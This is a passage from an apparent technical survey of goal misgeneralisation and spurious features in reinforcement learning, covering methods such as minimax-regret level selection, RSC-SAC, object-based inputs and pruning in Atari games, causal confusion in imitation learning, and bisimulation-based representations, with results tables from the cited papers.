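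Sometimes the training levels don't show which feature is spurious. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, reaching the line and reaching the yellow object were the same task, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the policy to reach lines. The designer has to decide whether the policy should follow shape or colour before adding levels that separate the two.

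### Finding the separating levels automatically

Moving the coin works because someone noticed that it was always at the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that doesn't depend on knowing the wrong cue in advance. Their approach concentrates training on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's own return:

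$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

If a policy runs to the end of the level regardless of where the coin is, its regret is zero when the coin is at the end and high when it isn't. If only one level in 100 has a moved coin and the policy gets half of those coins by accident, its average return is 0.995 out of 1, so ordinary training has little left to improve. But its regret in the moved-coin levels is 0.5, so a program that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing them.

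Choosing levels with the lowest return would be less reliable than choosing those with the highest regret. A level in which the coin is walled off always gives a return of zero, but the policy learns nothing from it. Its regret is also zero, since no policy could do better.

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret, over every possible mixture of levels $\Lambda$, is as small as possible:

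$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this objective. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If the share $\alpha$ of separating levels is no more than $\varepsilon$, ordinary training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, because this lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$. Whether it stops there depends on which solutions are easiest for the network to learn.

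If a policy can observe which level it is in and is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum under the minimax-regret objective, its return after deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mixture of levels. An ideal policy would have zero regret in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and hence in any mixture of them. If the policy can't observe everything, the bound must also include the regret that no single policy could avoid.

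This guarantee covers only the levels the program can choose. It also concerns only the policy's return, so a policy could still use a shortcut that works in all those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions in three gridworlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. In Cheese on a Dish, the wrong goal is to reach the dish, where the cheese usually is. Keys and Chests is similar to the earlier game. Separating levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels, and all of the test levels.

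The comparison method sampled levels at random from a fixed distribution. This is also known as domain randomisation, although here it varied the levels' contents rather than their appearance. The two regret-based methods kept a buffer of high-regret levels. One, robust prioritised level replay, finds such levels only by random sampling and then trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. They could only produce variations on separating levels that ACCEL had already found.

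Both methods need an estimate of regret, but the best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so in practice the estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also wrote programs that solved each maze and calculated the best return exactly.

| Game | Share of separating levels needed with random sampling | Results with regret-based training |
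|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every positive share tested |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every positive share with exact regret, but did worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was also robust in Cheese in the Corner at every positive share of separating levels. It found and multiplied these levels even when they made up only one in 100,000. Each of the other versions failed below a certain share.

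The failure in Keys and Chests came from underestimating regret. In a made-up example, suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest there. The best return on record is then 1, so if the current policy also earns 1, the estimated regret is zero, while the true regret is 2. When chests are rare, the agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance, so the method tended to overlook levels that would have corrected the policy. ACCEL's greater freedom seems to have made this worse by leading the search further in the wrong direction.

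If no training level places the cheese away from the corner, replaying or copying levels can't help. In a further experiment, ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralisation when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. The designer doesn't need to know that the corner is the wrong cue, but the editing program must be able to move the cheese away from it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the separating levels. Such a reward is easy to provide in a game that rewards only getting the coin. In other tasks, designers may not have considered such cases, so their reward function may be wrong there. *CoinRun* tried to do without this reward. Its ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") agent learned first from ordinary levels and then from levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information. The paper reports that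 the agent learned to pursue the coin.

Researchers who have no simulator to edit can train a policy inside a learned model of the environment. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) train a world model, a network that predicts the next image from recent images and actions, on recordings of seven games from the collection that includes CoinRun. The policy then practises inside the model's predictions. A version of prioritised level replay chooses which starting images to reuse, favouring those from which the policy did better than its value estimate had predicted. They report strong results on levels outside the recordings.

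This could make separating situations more frequent if the recordings contain any. But practice always begins from a recorded image. If every recording has the coin at the end, the world model has no examples of what happens when the coin is elsewhere, and choosing starting images more carefully is unlikely to fix that.

### Breaking correlations inside the state

Another approach creates the missing situations by recombining data the agent already has. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider states made up of separate numbers, some of which vary together because of a common cause that the agent doesn't observe. Their main example is a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because people are more active during the day. A policy trained on these data may drive as though brightness caused traffic, and fail when a special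 event fills the roads at night.

Their method, RSC-SAC, is based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that learns from a store of past experience. For some of the stored experiences, RSC-SAC picks one number in the state at random and replaces it with the same number from another experience. If $s_t^i$ is the number to replace, the donor $k$ is the experience with the highest value of

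$$\frac{(s_t^i-s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s_t^j-s_k^j)^2}$$

The donor should differ as much as possible in the chosen number and as little as possible in all the others.

In this invented example, the state has only two numbers, brightness and traffic, each from 0 to 1. The stored experience is a busy day with brightness 1.0 and traffic 0.9. One possible donor is another busy day, with brightness 0.9 and traffic 0.8, which scores $0.01/0.01=1$. The other is an empty night, with both at 0, which scores $1/0.81\approx1.23$. The night scores higher, so the method copies its brightness into the stored state, giving brightness 0 and traffic 0.9. The car now has an example of heavy traffic in the dark, which it never encountered on the road.

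The stored outcome no longer belongs to this new state. RSC-SAC therefore trains a model to predict the next state and the reward. Inside the model is a table $G$ of ones and zeros that records which inputs may affect which outputs, and training minimises

$$\|s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\|^2+\|r_t-\hat r_t\|^2+\lambda\|G\|_p$$

The first two terms measure prediction errors, and the last penalises every connection in the table. If brightness adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the traffic, the penalty favours removing the brightness connection. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and generated experience.

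The model learns from the same correlated data as the policy, which is a potential weakness. If two inputs always varied together exactly, you couldn't tell from the data which one mattered, and the penalty might remove the wrong one. In the driving task, the positions of individual cars probably help, because they affect what happens next in ways that brightness can't predict.

Ding and colleagues tested eight simulated driving and robot tasks, each with a correlation in training that changed in the test. In the brightness task, the training environment had many cars by day and none in the evening, and the test swapped the two. A score of 1 in the table equals the score of ordinary SAC in the training environment. The fourth column gives the best result among six other methods designed for robustness or better generalisation.

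| Task | Correlation in training | SAC, changed test | Best other method, changed test | RSC-SAC, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Daylight and traffic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Type of vehicle and its speed | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Behavior | The other driver is always aggressive | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
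| Lift | Colour and position of a cube | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Shape of a dirty patch and position of a cube | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Stack | Positions of a cube and a plate | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Distance of a door and height of its handle | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC did best in every task. In the training environments it scored between 0.92 and 1.06, so the extra robustness barely reduced its performance there. Some of the methods that train with small random or adversarial changes to the state did worse than ordinary SAC. In CarType, for instance, adding a little noise to a truck's speed doesn't produce examples of fast trucks, and training with uniform random noise scored 0.39, compared with 0.63 for SAC.

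In the last two tasks, both of the correlated features matter. A robot needs the positions of both the cube and the plate, so deleting either from the state would make the task impossible. The problem is that the policy treats one position as evidence of the other, which recombining the data addresses directly. Ding and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages SAC to use fewer inputs. It helped when one of the correlated features was irrelevant, but not when the policy needed both.

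The Behavior and Crossing results are harder to interpret as evidence about spurious features. In the Behavior test, the other driver slows down to block the car instead of speeding up to overtake, and in the Crossing test, pedestrians walk on red. The goal is the same, but a policy's score might fall because it was not trained on such behaviour, whether or not it relied on a spurious feature.

Both parts of the method contributed. In Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the table of connections, and to 0.66 without the method's way of perturbing the state. RSC-SAC worked well when altered experiences made up 20% to 70% of the data. With 1% it was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% performance fell in both the training and test environments.

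Swapping numbers can also break real connections. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, for example, so a policy trained on a state that combines a high speed with a short stopping distance would learn something false. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

The experiments tested the method only on states of 12 to 110 numbers, each with a definite meaning. In an image, no single number represents brightness or traffic, and replacing one pixel with a pixel from another image wouldn't turn day into night. To work on images, the method would first need a way to divide them into meaningful parts.

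### Adding noise to the game's rules

Changing what follows an action might also help, by pushing the agent off the habitual routes that cause policy confounding. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, added noise to the transition function in simplified versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. Let $p_{ij}$ be the original probability that a given action leads from state $i$ to state $j$, and $|S|$ the number of states. For each pair of states, they drew a random number $\delta_{ij}$ and changed the probability to

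$$\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because $\delta_{ij}$ can be positive where $p_{ij}$ is zero, moves that the original rules forbid become possible. For example, a ghost in PacMan could jump to a position that it couldn't normally reach in one step.

Bono and colleagues found that, in many cases, agents trained without noise did better in a noisy game than agents trained in that noisy game. They compared the two kinds of agent on 60 variations of the three games, averaging over 500 agents each time. The agents trained without noise did as well or better mainly when both kinds had explored much the same combinations of states and actions. When their exploration differed substantially, training in the noisy game tended to be better.

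The added noise preserves the goal, since PacMan still earns the same points for eating food and loses the same points when a ghost catches it. But it may not meet the other condition for a fair comparison, that the same policy can be best before and after the change. If a ghost might suddenly appear nearby, keeping a greater distance may become the better strategy. Bono and colleagues also drew new noise before each game, and the agent couldn't observe it, much as a simulated robot couldn't observe the change in gravity. A policy could therefore score lower in the noisy game because the game is harder or the agent lacks information, even if the policy doesn't rely on a spurious feature.

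Most of these agents also couldn't rely on spurious features in the usual sense, because they were tabular. They stored a separate value for every action in every complete state, so what they learned about one state didn't carry over to another that shared a feature with it. Bono and colleagues also ran some tests with a deep Q-network, but they leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

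They also compared Pong games in which the opponent's paddle moved at random with games in which it tended to follow the ball. Agents trained against one kind of paddle and tested against the other did slightly better than agents trained and tested against that second kind. The paper's text and figure caption contradict each other about which paddle was used for training. Either way, a tabular agent stores the positions of the ball and the paddle as parts of one state, so the result can't show whether a randomly moving paddle would teach a neural network to watch the ball.

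## Removing inputs and describing the state by objects

A designer who doesn't want a Pong policy to use the opponent's paddle can remove the paddle from the policy's input without changing the game. This requires an input with separable parts, which raw pixels don't provide, so much of the work on removing inputs describes the state by objects. A person or a procedure also has to decide which parts to remove.

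### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the Pong shortcut by reading the decision rules of an agent they had trained. The agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay. The researchers recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

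They suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation seems to fit agents that play from images better than the agent in which they found the shortcut, which got its object positions from the game's memory.

The image-based agents scored well, and their importance maps seemed sensible. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, both image-based and object-based agents fell to about the level of random play, although they could see the ball as well as before. One image-based agent that had completely outplayed the opponent in the original game could no longer return the ball.

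A screen with only one paddle is unfamiliar to a network, which might explain some of the drop. The LazyEnemy variation avoids this problem because it only makes the opponent pause, so every object looks normal. Agents did badly there too, so it is more likely that they relied on the opponent's paddle.

### From objects to a decision tree

The agents with readable rules were SCoBots, short for "successive concept bottleneck agents". A bottleneck is a stage that all the information must pass through, and in a SCoBot the quantities at each bottleneck have names that people understand. The policy works in three steps:

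$$s_t\ \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ }\ \Omega_t\ \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ }\ \Gamma_t\ \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ }\ a_t$$

The object detector $\omega$ turns the recent images $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. Each entry gives the object's class, current and previous coordinates, size, colour and, where available, orientation. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a fixed set of functions to this list, such as the distance between two objects along one axis or the speed of one object. The action selector $\rho$ uses the resulting numbers $\Gamma_t$ to choose the action $a_t$.

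Delfosse and colleagues first trained the action selector as a small neural network, using PPO for 20 million frames. An algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the relations. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the skier's horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

A person can prune an object, a property, a type of relation, or a relation between two particular objects. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both the original game and the version with an invisible opponent. The agents won points with steep returns that the opponent had trouble reaching. Because the policy no longer received the position of the opponent's paddle, that position couldn't influence the choice of action,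 a guarantee that few other repairs offer.

However, the pruned Pong agents also lost the objects' colours, several relations and two redundant actions. None of these changes seems likely to explain the recovery, but removing only the opponent would have been a cleaner test.

The table gives the scores from the paper's appendix, averaged over three training runs. "Guided" agents had some inputs removed and, in some games, received extra rewards.

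| Game | Image-based PPO | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
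| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

In Pong, pruning did not measurably reduce performance, probably because these agents received the ball's coordinates directly. In Boxing, the guided agents did clearly worse. The inputs removed in Boxing included the fighters' previous positions, which help to show how each fighter is moving, but we can't determine from the scores whether removing them caused the drop.

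The comparison with image-based agents depends on the version of the games. A quarter of the time, the version in the table repeats the agent's last action instead of the one it chose. In an older version with different settings, image-based PPO scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, well above any SCoBot score in the table.

### Extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, unguided agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys for points. Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward as well as the inputs, adding a reward for moving upwards and for moving along each platform in the correct direction. The new agents completed the level.

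The published code rewards the agent for progress but deducts nothing when the agent loses a life and returns to the start, so the agent can earn the reward for the same progress again. This added reward is therefore not potential-based shaping, the only kind that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. In Pong, they also tried rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and they report that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent. This is an alternative to pruning, but it too changes what the agent is trained to maximise.

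### Keeping the objects and deleting the background

A SCoBot needs a detector that can identify each object and measure its properties. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, proposed a simpler method called OCCAM, whose basic form needs only a box around each object. It deletes everything outside the boxes and gives the result to an ordinary image network. They compared several representations:

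| Representation | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image | The whole screen, in shades of grey |
| Object mask | The original pixels inside each box, and nothing outside |
| Binary mask | Identical white boxes |
| Class mask | Boxes shaded according to the kind of object |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each kind of object |
| Semantic vector | A list of object properties, with no image |

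Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents with each representation on the original games for 40 million frames, then tested them on modified games without further training. The next table shows average scores before and after changes to the games' appearance.

| Visual change | Ordinary image | Object mask | Binary mask | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, fighters recoloured | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
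| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 33.2 → 33.3 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 |

New colours barely affected the policies when they used binary masks and planes. The experiment nearly guaranteed this result, because the boxes came from OCAtari, a program that reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. A black car gets the same box as an orange one, so recolouring it doesn't change the binary mask. A detector that works from camera images might fail to find the recoloured car.

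Object masks keep the colours inside the boxes, so policies can still depend on colour. When the cars in Freeway were black, policies given object masks did no better than policies given the ordinary image.

In Amidar, drawing the enemies as pigs hardly affected the agent that saw the whole screen, but the agent with planes lost about four-fifths of its score. Labels may have caused this drop if the program assigned the pigs to a different plane from the one the policy had learned to use. This explanation is uncertain because class masks also use labels, and the agent that used them did no worse with pigs.

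### When the rules or the layout change

Object-based representations helped much less when the games' behaviour or layout changed.

| Change | Ordinary image | Object mask | Binary mask | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0 | 33.0 → 0 | 33.2 → 7.8 | 30.4 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
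| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 21 → −4.4 | 21 → 20.0 | 21 → 11.3 | 21 → 12.4 | 21 → −21 |

In Freeway, the agents had learned to cross moving traffic, and removing the road from the image did not prepare them for stationary cars. They may have failed partly because their policies got stuck. In a related version where the cars start and stop, agents given ordinary images scored 11.9 when the game always carried out their chosen action and 20.5 when it sometimes repeated the previous one at random. The agents had trained with these repeats, so removing them was a second change to the game.

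River Raid shows how removing an input can create a new shortcut. The player flies a jet along a river, and the masks remove the riverbanks. Hiding the banks did no harm in the original game, apparently because the agents learned the river's course by playing it. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the agents with masks lost more than 60% of their score, while the agent that could see the banks lost 15%. Without information about the banks, no policy could be expected to fly both rivers equally well.

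In Pong, agents trained with object masks scored 20 in LazyEnemy and 21 when the opponent was invisible, even though the masks still show the opponent's paddle. This complicates the case for pruning. Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing the shortcut doesn't require a symbolic description of the game. They suggest that image networks are biased towards nearby objects, so a network given only objects learns to follow the ball, which bounces off the agent's own paddle.

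This can't be the whole explanation. The agent with ordinary images used the same kind of network, and Pong has very little background to remove. In the same paper, an agent trained on ordinary images with a different algorithm, C51, scored 18 in LazyEnemy. When the game repeated actions at random, the LazyEnemy score fell to 12.1 with object masks and from 8.3 to 2.6 with class masks. With only three training runs for each representation, it's hard to separate the effect of the mask from the effects of the algorithm or chance.

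The semantic vector gives clearer evidence that describing the game by its objects can leave the shortcut in place. Without pruning, agents that used the vector lost LazyEnemy by the maximum 21 points and did almost as badly against an invisible opponent. The vector lists the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball in the same form, so agents can read the wrong cue as easily as the right one. The unpruned SCoBots failed in the same way.

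### Object channels and imperfect detectors

Planes, also called object channels, predate OCCAM. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added one channel for each detected object to the original image's red, green and blue channels. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020) likewise added simple object representations to a standard agent without needing to delete the pixels.

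*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as OCCAM, focuses on this design. The group's 2025 paper had treated planes as one of four masks and described the idea of masking as more important than the particular mask. The 2026 paper reports that object channels substantially improve robustness to modified games while agents remain competitive in the original ones. It also reports that agents trained on both object channels and raw pixels are more robust than agents trained on pixels alone and need less experience.

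Keeping the pixels alongside the channels may prevent failures like the one in River Raid, because the pixels still show the banks. But unlike pruning, it doesn't stop the policy from using the opponent's paddle, which the pixels also show. Any improvement must therefore come from the channels making better features easier to learn.

All these methods depend on finding the objects. Delfosse and colleagues imitated an imperfect detector by omitting objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The neural-network version of their agents learned about as well as it did without the noise in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents trained with the noise, and the errors were random. Systematic errors, such as always missing black cars, would be harder to handle. They also report that performance drops when a learned detector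 replaces the memory-based one at test time.

More recent methods find objects in less restrictive ways. Brown and Berseth (2026), in *SegDAC*, point out that most object-based methods use a fixed number of slots, must reconstruct the image, or need extra training losses. They instead propose a policy that receives "dynamic object tokens".

### When more information makes a policy worse

Giving a policy every available input and relying on training to sort out which ones matter can go wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this can happen when a policy learns by copying an expert's actions instead of maximising a reward.

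Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of a human driver can predict braking from the light, while a network trained with the dashboard covered has to predict it from the road. Both predict the recorded actions well, but on the road the network with the light as an input brakes only once the light is on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as a cause.

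The error does little harm on recordings of the expert driving, because the correlation still holds there. Once the network drives, its own actions determine when the light comes on, and the cue stops working.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several tasks. In the Atari games, including Pong, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions on new recordings more accurately but scored worse when they played.

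The paper reports the same pattern in an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies with and without the car's past positions as input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

De Haan and colleagues take this as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The evidence is less direct than that from their own experiments, because a position history contains much more than the previous action, including information that a good driver could use.

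### Choosing which inputs to keep

With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible subsets, so training a separate policy for each soon becomes impractical. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can act as any of them. A mask $G$ contains a 1 for every input to keep and a 0 for every input to hide, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([\,X\odot G,\ G\,]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs, and $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so hidden inputs become zero. The network $f$ also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. The masks are random during training.

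The next step is to find a good mask. If rewards are available, the program picks a mask, lets the corresponding policy act for one episode and records the return. It then fits a linear model that gives every input a weight $w_i$ according to how including that input affects the return. It chooses the next mask with probability

$$p(G)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_iG_i\Big)$$

so it tries promising inputs more often as the evidence accumulates.

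Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving policy has two inputs, the road and the brake light. Its return is 10 with the road alone, 2 with both inputs, and 0 with the light alone or with neither. Including the road raises the average return from 0 to 6, while including the light lowers it from 5 to 1. The program should therefore keep the road and hide the light, even though the light helped predict the expert's actions.

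If no reward is available, the algorithm can query the expert about the situations where the differently masked policies disagree most. De Haan and colleagues report that this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger, a common method that repeatedly queries the expert about situations the learner has reached. The queries only need to distinguish between masks, because the network has already learned how to act under each one.

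The linear model can be misleading when inputs are redundant. If either of two cues is enough to act well, hiding one may make no difference, and the weights may not show that the policy needs at least one of them. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate causes. For example, masking single pixels would not isolate a brake light that moves within the camera image.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes the state in which an episode begins and uses the results to decide which inputs to mask, without using rewards or querying the expert. The method may mask more inputs than necessary, but varying the starting state reduces this excess. In two simulated tasks, CartPole and Reacher, the masked policies performed almost as well as policies whose confusing inputs a person had removed.

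Reinforcement learning from rewards can use the same kind of deletion. The pole-balancing experiment in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* covered three variants of the task's physics. Its agent, CausalPPO, received only the four real state variables, and the survey reports that it closed between 99.8% and 100% of the gap caused by the eight spurious ones.

Some researchers want agents to learn for themselves which variables to ignore. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) argue that existing methods tend to make the underlying algorithm much more complicated, and propose a simpler method for states made of separate variables.

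Selecting inputs by their effect on the return can reveal a spurious cue only if the cue fails during testing. The brake light fails as a cue as soon as the learner drives. In ordinary Pong, however, the opponent's paddle follows the ball no matter who is playing, so it remains a reliable cue. SCoBots scored 17.2 there with all their inputs and 17.5 after pruning, with standard deviations of nearly 2 points. A difference this small would not have justified deleting the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues deleted it because they had read the decision tree and saw that the agent relied on the wrong object.

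## Learning representations that ignore irrelevant features

Delfosse and colleagues could delete the opponent's paddle because it was a separate item in a list and they knew it was causing the problem. This isn't possible when the input is raw pixels or when nobody has noticed the irrelevant cue. The alternative is to train the network to discard irrelevant information itself. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation into a vector $z$, which the rest of the policy uses to choose actions. The goal is an invariant representation, meaning that $z$ stays the same when only irrelevant features change. The main difficulty is giving the encoder a training signal that separates irrelevant features from relevant ones.

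### States that lead to the same rewards

One possible signal is the reward. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. For a dishwashing robot, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar. Since the slightest difference in reward would break this relation, researchers usually work with a distance instead:

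$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big|+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),P(\cdot|s_j,a);d\big)\Big]$$

The first term compares immediate rewards. The second compares the distributions of next states by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the future.

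Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two Freeway screens that have the chicken and cars in the same places but different scenery. The rewards are equal, so the first term is zero. Any action moves the chicken and cars the same way on both screens, so the next two screens also differ only in scenery and are at most $D$ apart. Therefore $D\leq cD$, and since $c$ is less than 1, $D$ must be zero. If moving up completes a crossing on one screen but not on the other, the distance is at least $0.1\times1=0.1$ when $c=0.9$, however similar the screens look.

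Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this distance into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It takes pairs of recorded experiences and adjusts the encoder to reduce

$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

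so that distances between vectors match distances in behaviour. Here $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next vector, $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for this model, and the bars mark vectors that training treats as fixed in that term. The loss uses the actions the agent actually took, because finding the maximum over all actions is impractical. Many earlier encoders learned by reconstructing the image, which forced them to keep details such as clouds.

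Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles, and natural videos. SLAC, a reconstruction method, generally did best with plain backgrounds. With the circles, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods began to decline, and with videos DBC did substantially better than the others. In a simulated highway task, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC without a special representation and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method. DBC's crashes were less violent than SAC's but more violent than DeepMDP's.

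Most of these tests measured how well an agent learns amid distractions, since the same kind of distraction was present throughout training. In the experiment closest to an intervention test, agents were trained with circles and tested on videos, and Zhang and colleagues report that DBC's representation carried over. However, *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) later tested several methods on five robot tasks with changed backgrounds. DBC averaged 608 and domain randomisation 618, so DBC's learned distance had no overall advantage over varying the training scenes.

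Bisimulation discards only features that have no effect on present or future rewards. In Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle affects rewards because it determines whether the opponent can return the ball. Even a perfect bisimulation encoder would therefore keep the paddle, and the policy could still use it to locate the ball.

### When rewards are rare

The argument that the representation ignores scenery can also show that it ignores everything else. Suppose an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge has never earned a point. All the rewards it has seen are zero, so the reward term is zero for every pair of states. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two states, then once again $D\leq cD$, so $D=0$. An encoder that maps every screen to the same vector minimizes the training loss, but a policy that receives this vector can't tell where the agent is and is unlikely to find the first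 reward.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove a general version of this. For the distance that DBC uses, which depends on the current policy,

$$\max_{i,j} d_\pi(s_i,s_j)\leq\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{i,j}\big|r_i^\pi-r_j^\pi\big|$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are the weights on the reward and future terms, and $r_i^\pi$ is the reward the policy expects in state $i$. The original distance considers every action, so it doesn't collapse if some untried action would earn a reward.

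Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure, in which the vectors grow without limit because errors in the learned model feed back into the distances. This happened to DBC on a version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, that rewarded the agent only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. Plain SAC solved this version, but it also failed when they added irrelevant random numbers to the state.

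Their remedy caps the length of the vectors to prevent the runaway growth. It also adds a bonus for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, which supplies some reward early on, and requires the encoder to retain enough information to show which action led from one state to the next. The combination solved the noisy CartPole task and did better than DBC on two simulated robot tasks, with and without video backgrounds. The bonus changes the reward, but it should fade as the model's predictions improve.

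*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) uses action-bisimulation, which builds the representation around what the agent can control instead of around reward. This avoids depending on rare rewards, but features the agent can't control can still be relevant, such as a traffic light that a driver needs to see.

### Comparing environments

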